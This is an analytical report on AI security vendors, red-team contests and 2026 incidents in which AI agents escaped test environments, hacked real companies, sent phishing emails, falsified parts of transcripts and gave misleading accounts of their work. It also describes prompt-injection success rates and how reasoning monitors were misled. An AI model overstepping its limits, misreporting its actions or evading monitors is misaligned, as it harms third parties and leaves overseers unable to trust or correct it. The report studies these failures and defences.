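A vendor's product could have blocked the deletion if it had been placed between the agent and the database. But on a platform like Replit's, the platform's owner decides what goes there. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, and promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Replit could make these changes for all its customers at once, whereas an outside vendor would have had to sell its product to each of them.

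The case also shows the risk of relying on the agent's own account. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Action logs and recovery tools are most useful when a person can use them without going through the agent.

### What vendors claimed after the Hugging Face attack

Several vendors wrote about the attack within weeks, and some acknowledged the limits of their products. Cyberhaven's *Agent Containment Lessons From OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach* (2026) states that "no security vendor's product would have stopped this specific incident." In *Why the OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Changes the Conversation on Agentic AI Security* (2026), Entrust concedes that its product wouldn't have prevented the escape but claims that it would limit what an escaped agent could do next. These admissions are credible because they run against the companies' commercial interests,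 but the claims that follow them still need evidence.

In July, for example, Cyberhaven argued that OpenAI had been able to "catch the drift" because it recorded its agents' behaviour. OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, showed that staff had let the run continue after the June alert, and that the company hadn't connected its agents with the attack until a week after the attack ended. The records were valuable for reconstructing the events but did little to prevent them.

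PointGuard AI's *Lessons from the OpenAI Incident* acknowledges that a stronger content filter wouldn't have stopped the attack. It recommends "guardian agents" that contain other agents within milliseconds. Stopping a single command like the one at Replit does require an immediate response. But at OpenAI, two weeks passed between the first alert and the attack, so a decision within a day might have been enough.

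Fiddler AI's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Is Every AI Team's Cautionary Tale* makes the boldest claim, presenting runtime guardrails as what keeps an agent's unexpected path from becoming a breach. Testing that claim would require records of what the agents did, which OpenAI shared with METR but didn't publish in full. Check Point, which owns the maker of Lakera Guard, used the attack to promote its agent security product but didn't say the product would have stopped it.

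Elastic, which sells conventional intrusion detection, made a more specific case. It matched the publicly known stages of the attack at Hugging Face with detection rules that its customers can already switch on, though it said it wasn't claiming complete coverage. It also replayed the attack with invented data and showed its software combining the separate alerts into a single description of what happened. The replay shows how the product is meant to work, but it's weak evidence of how well it would perform, because Elastic already knew what the attack looked like. The general approach is still plausible, since Hugging Face detected the real attack in much the same way.

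Independent sources support types of control more than particular products. The research firm Forrester recommends giving models under test as few tools, credentials and network connections as possible, and deciding in advance when to stop a test. It warns that security designs which assume good intentions will miss this kind of failure. Forrester promotes its own framework, so it isn't disinterested. A page from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises companies to judge an agent's whole sequence of actions, because each one may look harmless by itself. Neither source shows whether a particular vendor's version of these controls would have caught OpenAI's agents.

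Entrust's point that an agent shouldn't be able to write its own record has better support. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to alter the record of a model's actions affected the logs its monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. A vendor that stores action logs where the agent can't reach them is useful whichever account is right.

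### Whether the gravest risks are out of vendors' reach

The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents both happened in OpenAI's own research. This supports the main objection to counting vendors' products as protection against misalignment, which is that the most dangerous systems will appear inside laboratories before any customer can use them. A laboratory may run a new model without its usual safeguards, as OpenAI did, and give it far more computing power than customers can buy. A product that a retailer installs has no effect on what happens inside the laboratory.

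Some of the problem also began in training. OpenAI found that cheating and probing systems outside the assigned task became more common over training runs that contributed to the research model. The automatic scoring sometimes rewarded this behaviour, which reinforced it. A monitor can reveal such a problem, but the laboratory has to change the training to fix it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

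Vendors could still protect against these risks if laboratories bought their monitors. Laboratories do use outside security companies, and OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to help check its findings. The monitoring tool that raised the alerts could well be a commercial product, but OpenAI doesn't name its maker in the technical report. It looked for signs of intrusion, such as unusual network activity. OpenAI describes the monitors that read its models' reasoning as part of its own development process. The public accounts of these incidents don't show any frontier laboratory using a commercial product to watch its agents for misalignment.

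A laboratory has good reasons to build that kind of monitor itself. OpenAI's models stated their attempts at deception openly in their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a large advantage over one that sees only actions. Laboratories guard this reasoning closely. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty extracts, to protect its intellectual property. An outside vendor would need the same access, and a company that rents a model probably cannot grant it.

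The objection is more serious if the agent is more capable than its monitor. The calculation about a ten-step breach assumed that each step gave the reviewer a new, independent chance to catch the agent. A very capable agent might learn what the reviewer flags and make every step look routine, and then the reviewer would be hardly more likely to catch it over ten steps than in one. A buyer can't infer from the judge's high detection rate in *StepShield* how well it would perform against an agent that was trying to fool it.

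Controls that don't depend on judging the agent's intentions avoid part of this problem. Removing the network connection, for example, works equally well however clever the agent is. But OpenAI's agents found flaws in the software that enforced their limits, so even these controls need independent layers behind them. OpenAI is adding separate controls at several levels for this reason. Vendors sell some of these layers, and a laboratory could buy them even if it built its own reasoning monitor.

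Defenders of the vendors reply that most agents will work in ordinary companies, where people can study early failures while the damage is still small. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Vendors could add to this record because they see many companies' agents. If one run in a million broke a limit in a way worth studying, a company with 100,000 runs a month would see one case every ten months on average, while a vendor monitoring 50 million runs a month would see 50 cases a month.

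Finding those 50 would be difficult because, at the 5.6% false-positive rate of the *StepShield* judge, the vendor would also get about 2.8 million false alerts a month. Its customers might also refuse to let it read their records, or keep as little of the conversation as Uber does. And failures in companies may be milder than those in laboratories. If OpenAI's experiments are right, the safeguards around its commercial products make attacks on outside systems more than 100 times rarer, so researchers may learn little about a model that runs without those safeguards by studying the agents that vendors see.

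Early failures also help only if someone investigates them. A team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse the training data. Vendors usually have neither, but if their customers agreed, they could report the incidents that deserve such an investigation.

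## What security vendors give to safety research and frontier laboratories

A security vendor could lower catastrophic risk even if its product never stops a dangerous agent. It might publish research that makes models harder to attack, or test a frontier model before release and find a danger the developer missed. This work can reach far more people than a guardrail on one company's application, because a weakness that a laboratory fixes in its model disappears from every application built on that model. But the laboratory has to use the vendor's work, so the best evidence of its effect is what laboratories and governments did with it.

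### Gray Swan's contests for attacking agents

Gray Swan sells AI security and runs public contests in which people try to make agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI in March and April 2025. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent and a goal for the attacker. In one, the attacker had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun, although the assistant had information showing that its user was 14.

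Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they were attacking. Software judged each attack first, and government experts settled appeals. Hiding the models' names and using outside judges gave some protection against favouritism towards the sponsors, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Attackers who planted instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for those who typed to the agent directly.

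The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within ten tries. High rates were predictable for models in the contest, because the researchers had chosen attacks that worked there. But the attacks also worked on two models that had not taken part, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. More capable models were not reliably harder to fool, so laboratories can't count on general progress to solve the problem.

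In Gray Swan's next contest, attackers also had to hide what they had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant that marks an urgent message as read and leaves it out of its summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses a deadline. Across 41 scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

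If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about eight attempts on Gemini and about 138 on Claude. Real attackers would usually need more, because contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. That makes it more plausible that one attack could succeed at thousands of companies, even if they use different models.

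### Whether laboratories used the results

Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, received the full set. Staff from both institutes, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, co-wrote the paper. Anthropic has also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, in its own evaluations. The developer Reflection used both Shade and the contest to test a new model, as described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and is helping to pay for Gray Swan's next public bounty.

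Laboratories therefore use this vendor's work to measure their models. It is harder to show that the work made any model safer. Claude did best in the later contest, and Anthropic receives the attack data, but Claude models were already the most robust in the 2025 contest. A laboratory could settle the question by training a model on half of the attacks and testing it on the other half.

The contests are mainly relevant to hijacked agents. Their scenarios involve leaked data, unauthorised payments and sabotaged code, so a good score is weak evidence about whether a model would help someone make a weapon or break its limits without an attacker's influence.

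Public leaderboards may also help laboratories and governments find the skilled staff they need to test their safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

### Lakera's benchmark and the effect of acquisitions

Lakera, which makes Lakera Guard, built an agent-security benchmark, b3, from attacks by players of its online hacking game. The researchers stop a simulated agent when its model reads an attack, and score only what the model does next. This lets them compare models without building a complete agent around each one. Of the about 30 models they tested, those that reason before answering tended to be more secure, but larger models weren't generally more secure. Gray Swan's 2025 contest showed no consistent benefit from reasoning, so reasoning alone isn't enough reason for a buyer to choose a model.

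UK AISI staff co-wrote the b3 paper. Dziemian and colleagues cite the benchmark as one of the first to collect attacks on agents from a large crowd. Neither fact shows that a laboratory changed a model because of b3, so the evidence of use is weaker than for Gray Swan's contests.

The security company Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera in September 2025, and Lakera published b3 the following month. The sale didn't prevent publication, but most of the work on b3 must have come before the sale. Larger companies also bought three similar vendors. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and F5 bought CalypsoAI.

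Cisco built a research group around staff from Robust Intelligence and released an open-weight model that helps security teams analyse threats. This research serves ordinary security work more than the study of frontier models. F5 helped write the NSS Labs paper that recommends runtime controls, which F5 sells. These examples are consistent with a new owner steering research towards its existing customers, but they are too few to establish that this happens. A larger company could also give researchers more money and attack data than a start-up could.

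OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, whose open-source software tests LLM applications for weaknesses. The purchase gives OpenAI direct control of the vendor's tests and could help it find problems sooner. Other laboratories may be less willing to depend on a tool that a competitor owns.

Founders' backgrounds explain some of the differences between vendors. Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University on attacks against models, and its co-founder Andy Zou is affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk. HiddenLayer's founders came from the security company Cylance and sell mainly to corporate security departments. Lakera and Robust Intelligence are harder to classify because their founders were machine-learning researchers with no particular focus on catastrophic risk. A vendor's customers probably matter more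 than its founders, because a firm that works for frontier laboratories has to study frontier models.

### What Irregular does

Irregular, an Israeli company, is the clearest case of a commercial security firm with direct influence on frontier risk. Laboratories hire it to test how well their unreleased models can hack, and it doesn't sell guardrails. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Irregular's clients. Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million.

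Irregular describes its testing method in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Before a model's release, the company typically runs thousands of simulations or more on it and on an older model for comparison. The hardest simulations test whether a model can carry out an entire cyberattack on its own, from exploring a company's network to stealing data and avoiding detection. Results are usually due within 48 to 72 hours.

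Laboratories use test results from firms such as Irregular to decide what safeguards a model needs. If Irregular found that a new model could attack a power company unaided, the laboratory could strengthen its filters or delay the release, and that decision would affect everyone who used its service. Guardrail vendors don't have comparable influence when they protect an ordinary company's application.

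Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote a 2024 RAND report on preventing the theft of AI models. Google DeepMind refers to the report's security levels in its safety framework, so a laboratory has used his published research as well as his company's tests.

### How models under test reached real systems

Many of Irregular's tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden text. Laboratories switch off their hacking filters for these tests, as OpenAI did for ExploitGym. In 2026, models from four laboratories reached the internet during Irregular's tests and broke into real systems.

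| Laboratory | When it became public | What its models broke into |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 and September 9 | Real systems in four incidents, over seven runs |
| OpenAI | August 4 | A website with the same name as a fictional target |
| Meta | Early August | One company |
| Google | September 18 | Three companies' systems |

These cases are separate from the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw to get out. Here the internet connection was already open. Each laboratory's prompt or test plan treated the exercise as a simulation, and OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic both say their models were told they had no internet access.

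The fullest figures come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents spanning six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. Automated checks flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, and Anthropic reports that it found no other case as serious.

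In four of the seven runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it identified the target as real. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

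The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions, and nor had Anthropic or Irregular. The known harm was far below California's threshold for catastrophe, but the models that carried out the intrusions were unreleased or newly developed and running without their usual filters, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them.

### Faulty tests or misaligned models?

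In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access. By September it had changed its assessment, and it now describes two forms of misalignment: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

The researchers tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points in its original run and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

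Irregular's faulty exercise revealed more severe misalignment than Anthropic's ordinary pre-release testing had, but it also harmed real companies. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its own tests, which should provide the same information without an open internet connection.

The company also checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's repeated, mistaken claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor. Access to a model's reasoning therefore helps less when that reasoning is misleading. Anthropic made these judgements about its own products after it knew what had happened.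 METR has agreed to investigate independently.

### Irregular's explanation and its critics

In an account published on August 14, Irregular attributes the problem to a single scenario, in which a model had to help a dishonest employee steal data. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real website. The instructions gave the target's address inside the simulation, but in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, a model went to the real site instead.

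The account conflicts with Anthropic's, which says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. A matching name explains why Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company, but it doesn't explain the PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets. An open internet connection could explain all three incidents. Irregular can reasonably call that connection one underlying problem, but changing the name would have left most of the problem in place.

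Irregular also says that misconduct is hard to find in these tests because the models spend all their time hacking. Existing monitors flag most of the permitted activity along with the misconduct. This is a fair point about software that judges individual actions, and it is an extreme case of the base-rate problem. But if a test should have no internet access, any connection to an outside address means something is wrong, and that is much easier to detect. An ordinary network rule could block the connection regardless of what the model was trying to do.

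The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular's post never gives the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one incident. He also said that outsiders had no way to check the company's claims without dates or the names of the people responsible for the repairs. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling the service.

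Other experts disagree about how avoidable the failure was. Matthew Mittelsteadt, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that blocking internet access was among "basic control measures." Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that testers probably need new best practices. His company does similar work, so he has an interest in judging the testers leniently. Both views can be right, because blocking internet access was basic, but testing a model safely with access deliberately switched on is still difficult.

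Irregular's leaders have since been more direct. Co-founder Omer Nevo acknowledged in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that the company had more to do. In November, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the fix was simple and took less than a day. A fix that easy makes the failure harder to excuse, because Anthropic's earliest incident was in January and neither company found the open connections until July.

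### An opinion article on Irregular and effective altruism

Some commentary used the incidents against the whole AI safety field. Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), an opinionated article, calls Irregular an "Effective Altruist firm." Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of AI safety. The article says that Nevo sits on the board of Effective Altruism Israel and that the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz's Good Ventures was Irregular's first investor.

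The article argues from these links that Irregular, Anthropic and their allies are promoting fear of "rogue" AI to distract from their own negligence. The charge of negligence is well supported, since both companies left the connection open. The article is also right that Mythos stopped when Anthropic made it unmistakable that the target was real. But the model continued despite weaker warnings, which is evidence of both misalignment and a badly designed test.

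The founders' connections don't show that either company invented the danger, and the article gives no evidence that those connections affected how Irregular configured its tests. Lahav is also an unlikely promoter of what the article calls an apocalyptic ideology, since he told the Bloomberg event that the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade was "very close to zero."

A safety organisation that shares donors or staff with a testing firm should disclose the connection when it comments on that firm's mistakes. It should do so even if the connection did not influence the comment, so that readers can judge for themselves.

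### What access to unreleased models can cost

Irregular's role with the laboratories makes both its successes and its mistakes matter more. Suppose a tester runs 5,000 advanced simulations on each of 20 models a year. If one run in 10,000 breaks into a real system, there would be ten break-ins a year. Each may do little harm now, but the models are getting better at hacking, and a tester often works with the newest ones while their filters are off.

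Stopping the tests would leave laboratories to release models without knowing what they could do. Isolating the tests properly removes much of the risk while still letting laboratories learn this. The tests would lose some realism, since real attackers use the internet, but testers can copy useful websites and software into the simulation. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access entirely until it has a new process for containing models. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic now requires outside organisations testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use hardened environments without internet access.

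Better records would help when isolation fails. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a tester may discover a fault months after delivering its results. The customer then needs to know which of its runs used the faulty configuration. A contract can require the tester to keep that information and report any fault it finds later.

### Whether a paid tester can be independent

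Irregular's customers are the companies whose models it tests. These companies can hire another tester, so one that delivers unwelcome results or delays a launch may lose business. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and many of the ratings proved far too high.

Laboratories also have a reason to want accurate tests, because missing a dangerous ability could harm their users and their reputation. Companies have long paid outsiders to attack their networks for the same reason. There is no public evidence that Irregular softened a result to please a customer. Its commercial relationships more clearly affected what the public learned and when.

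On August 7 a spokesperson for Irregular declined to say whether any other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's incidents became public six weeks later. Irregular then said it had told the relevant developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). The company says it timed its own report to follow its customers' statements. Confidentiality is normal in security work, and Irregular says it made sure the affected organisations were notified. But other testers with a similar fault might have looked for it sooner if they had known how many laboratories were involved.

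Publicly funded organizations can also make technical mistakes. At UK AISI, a government body, agents that were deliberately given internet access went beyond their task in July. Martin reports that Mythos 5 created fake identities and sent phishing emails to real software developers. UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

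The institute's report was much more informative than Irregular's. According to The Record, it named the models, counted the incidents, gave detection times and promised an independent review. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) then explained what the institute had changed before resuming most of its tests. Such openness may be easier for a government tester because it doesn't need the laboratory's next contract, but one comparison can't separate the effects of funding and management.

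Similar questions arise when a vendor's leaders have other roles. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. Gray Swan also tests OpenAI's models. His knowledge may be useful in both jobs, but a contest result that favoured OpenAI would be more convincing if someone without that connection had checked it.

Anthropic has set stricter rules for a new group of outside evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says the evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or taking its funding. A paid contractor would seem to fail that condition. Six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. METR may publish its analysis, but Anthropic can require it to remove some kinds of confidential information.

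Six people can examine only part of a laboratory's work. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Commercial firms could supply the staff and testing equipment that a small nonprofit lacks. Laboratories could limit the conflict of interest by paying into a common fund and letting a government institute choose the tester, receive the full results and decide when to publish them.

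## How vendors use the word "safety" and what that does to the field

Gray Swan uses the word "safety" to sell both its tests of frontier models and the guardrail it offers to ordinary companies. Researchers who study catastrophic risk associate the word with weapons and loss of human control. On most vendors' websites, it means that a chatbot won't abuse customers or leak their data. Someone who confuses the two meanings might think a company's guardrail protects the public from a catastrophe.

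### How eight companies describe their products

Gray Swan (2024) launched as an "AI safety and security company" with two founders of the Center for AI Safety on its leadership team. By November 2026, it claimed that all the leading laboratories used its technology to evaluate the "safety and alignment" of their main models.

Other vendors talk more about security. Check Point's *AI Security Solutions*, the page that now covers Lakera's line of business, doesn't use the word "safety", though it promises to stop "unsafe" actions. Noma Security (2025) calls its product a security platform, and Palo Alto Networks describes its controls on agents' identities purely in security terms. The Cisco entry in SourceForge's software directory, *Compare the Top AI Guardrails as of June 2026*, also uses only security terms, apart from a promise that companies can use AI "safely". WitnessAI and NVIDIA,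 which offers a free guardrail toolkit, use both "safety" and "security". Companies often rewrite their websites, so the table dates each description.

| Company | Date | Description | Harms named |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | October 2026 | Enforces "safety, compliance, and policy" | Toxic or biased content, data leaks, prompt injection, breaches of brand rules |
| WitnessAI | November 2026 | A security and governance platform that makes AI "safe to use and deploy" | Data leaks, jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful or off-brand replies |
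| Gray Swan | November 2026 | Helps companies deploy AI "safely and securely" | Misbehaving agents, hostile inputs, unsafe outputs |
| Check Point, including Lakera | November 2026 | "AI security" | Data loss, prompt injection, harmful outputs, unsafe actions by agents |
| Noma Security | 2025 | Keeps agents "aligned, compliant, and secure" | Malicious prompts, rogue outputs, unsafe behaviour |
| NVIDIA (NeMo Guardrails) | August 2026 | "Safety and trust features" | Undesirable output, unintended model behaviour |
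| Cisco (AI Defense), in SourceForge's directory | June 2026 | A "comprehensive security solution" | Unapproved AI use by staff, data leaks, attacks on applications |
| Palo Alto Networks (agent identities) | May 2026 | Security and compliance | Permissions that outlast the job, actions nobody can trace |

HiddenLayer emphasizes safety and Check Point emphasizes security, yet both promise to stop data leaks, prompt injection and harmful replies. A buyer therefore learns little from the label and has to read the list of harms. None of the descriptions in the table mentions mass casualties or weapons, although Gray Swan's public benchmarks cover chemical and biological risks. Lakera's *Toxic Content Generation* has a category for weapons, but its examples are firearms, knives and other personal weapons. Buyers can add their own categories.

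Noma's word "aligned" also comes from AI safety research, but Noma seems to mean an agent that follows the buyer's rules. Noma writes of "ensuring" this in its press release, but no vendor has published evidence strong enough to justify that word.

### Why the industry calls this safety

Vendors can fairly reply that they use the word as their customers do. Lakera's product documentation page *Content Moderation* says the software keeps applications from generating "harmful or embarrassing content". A 2025 Lakera sales page warns of reputational and legal risk, and WitnessAI's *Enterprise AI Security and Governance* lists exposed intellectual property, leaked data and a damaged reputation. A security chief who reads these pages is unlikely to expect the products to prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

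This usage extends well beyond security vendors. Internet platforms have long called their content moderation "trust and safety". Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes Llama Guard, a free filter from Meta, as a "content moderation and safety tool" that covers violence, sexual material and personal data. Cloudflare adds that MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, uses Llama Guard to evaluate the safety of models.

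Mistral, a French company that trains its own models, has a similar filter. Its *Moderation & Guardrailing* includes categories for tailored medical, financial and legal advice, and defines jailbreaking as an attempt to get round a model's "safety guidelines". Model developers therefore helped establish this meaning of "safety", and it would be unfair to say vendors invented it.

Some vendors also combine safety and security in a single product. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* describes a firewall that guards against leaks of personal data and also blocks "unsafe or harmful content". The start-up Repello AI, in a Cloud Security Alliance listing from August 2026, offers to find "safety and security threats" without distinguishing them. Combining the two makes commercial sense because one piece of software can check for both at the same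 point.

The defence works well for HiddenLayer, which lists the harms beside the word. It works less well for Gray Swan's slogan, which invites companies to "enforce good behavior" with the technology that laboratories use to evaluate their models. Finding a model's weaknesses before release is a different job from blocking attacks in live traffic, so a laboratory's trust in the testing is weak evidence that the guardrail works. Gray Swan also claims the highest block rate and lowest false-positive rate on the market, but its home page gives no figures for either.

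### Britain's safety institute becomes a security institute

The British government uses "security" for some of the gravest AI risks. On February 14, 2025, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and it would gain a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

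Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no survey. He also said that his department would handle bias through other programmes, and that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute could therefore still work on misalignment under its new name.

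Some of the press saw a larger change. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the renaming a significant departure from the original mandate. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed out that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected for another reason. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), she warned that "under the banner of security" the government might examine military AI superficially and approve it before it was ready. She wanted evaluation to be independent of industry partnerships. Her concern was reasonable, because the government had announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as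 the UK institute's new name.

The institute's later work supports Kyle on the severe risks. Its testers have repeatedly broken laboratories' safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, which superficial scrutiny would be unlikely to achieve. That record provides little evidence about military systems, which were Khlaaf's subject. The critics were right that the institute had dropped some social questions.

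Britain uses the two words in nearly the opposite way from vendors. For its AI Security Institute, "security" includes biological weapons, while "safety" had come to suggest bias and speech as well. In vendors' brochures, "security" usually means prompt injection and data leaks. An official who deals with both could easily misjudge what a product covers, whichever word the vendor uses.

### Lists that put laboratories and vendors together

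Market lists add to the confusion. New Market Pitch's *AI Safety*, dated June 17, 2026, ranks ten "AI safety" start-ups. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which both want to build extremely capable AI, top the list. Noma, WitnessAI and Gray Swan are further down. So are LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, and Braintrust, which helps companies notice when an AI application gets worse.

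The publisher sells a report on this market and benefits from defining it broadly. The ranking sorts the companies into categories such as frontier laboratories and agent security, so a careful reader can tell them apart. It is evidence of how people in the business use the term, but it doesn't show that these companies reduce the same risks.

Directories are even less careful. SourceForge's list of guardrails includes Granica, whose software reduces the cost of storing data. *Gray Swan AI*, an entry in an online tool directory, calls the company "the AI safety company" and mixes up its two main products. It describes Cygnal as the attack tool and Shade as the defence, while Gray Swan's own site describes them the other way round.

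Conflating "safety" with "security" is common but far from universal, and the security press tends to be more precise. When Check Point announced it was buying Lakera, SecurityWeek described Lakera as a specialist in security for AI agents and called Pangea, which CrowdStrike was buying, an "AI security firm".

### When the charge of safetywashing fits

Critics call misleading use of the "safety" label "safetywashing". In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) apply the term to work that people take for safety research but that improves safety no more than it improves a model's other qualities. They worried mainly that a laboratory could train a bigger model, see its scores rise on "safety" benchmarks, and advertise the result as progress on safety.

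They devised a test for benchmarks that allow this. They first gave each model a score for general ability, using 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning:

ability of model i = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼwⱼ

Here Bᵢⱼ is the result of model i on test j, rescaled so every test has the same average and spread. The weights wⱼ come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. For chat models, this single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results.

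They then compared the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. If no models tie, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 0.8, or 80%. A safety benchmark with a correlation that high mostly measures ability.

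About half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with ability. The correlation was 82.2% for a test of moral knowledge and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, the correlations ran from −28.4% to −42.8%, so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to break. Developers therefore couldn't expect the problem to disappear as models improved, so work on jailbreaks passes the test.

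That finding suits vendors, especially Gray Swan, which sells protection against jailbreaks. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, and two of the center's founders were leading Gray Swan when it launched, the same month the paper came out. The researchers published their code, so others can check the numbers, and the result is consistent with Davies's later observation that protection improves mainly through effort.

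A guardrail would pass too, since software outside a model adds nothing to the model's abilities. But a guardrail can pass without being effective, and Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. Vendors face a different accusation, that they present ordinary security as protection from extreme risk. This accusation fits only if a vendor leads its audience to believe that its product reduces catastrophic risk and the product does little about that risk.

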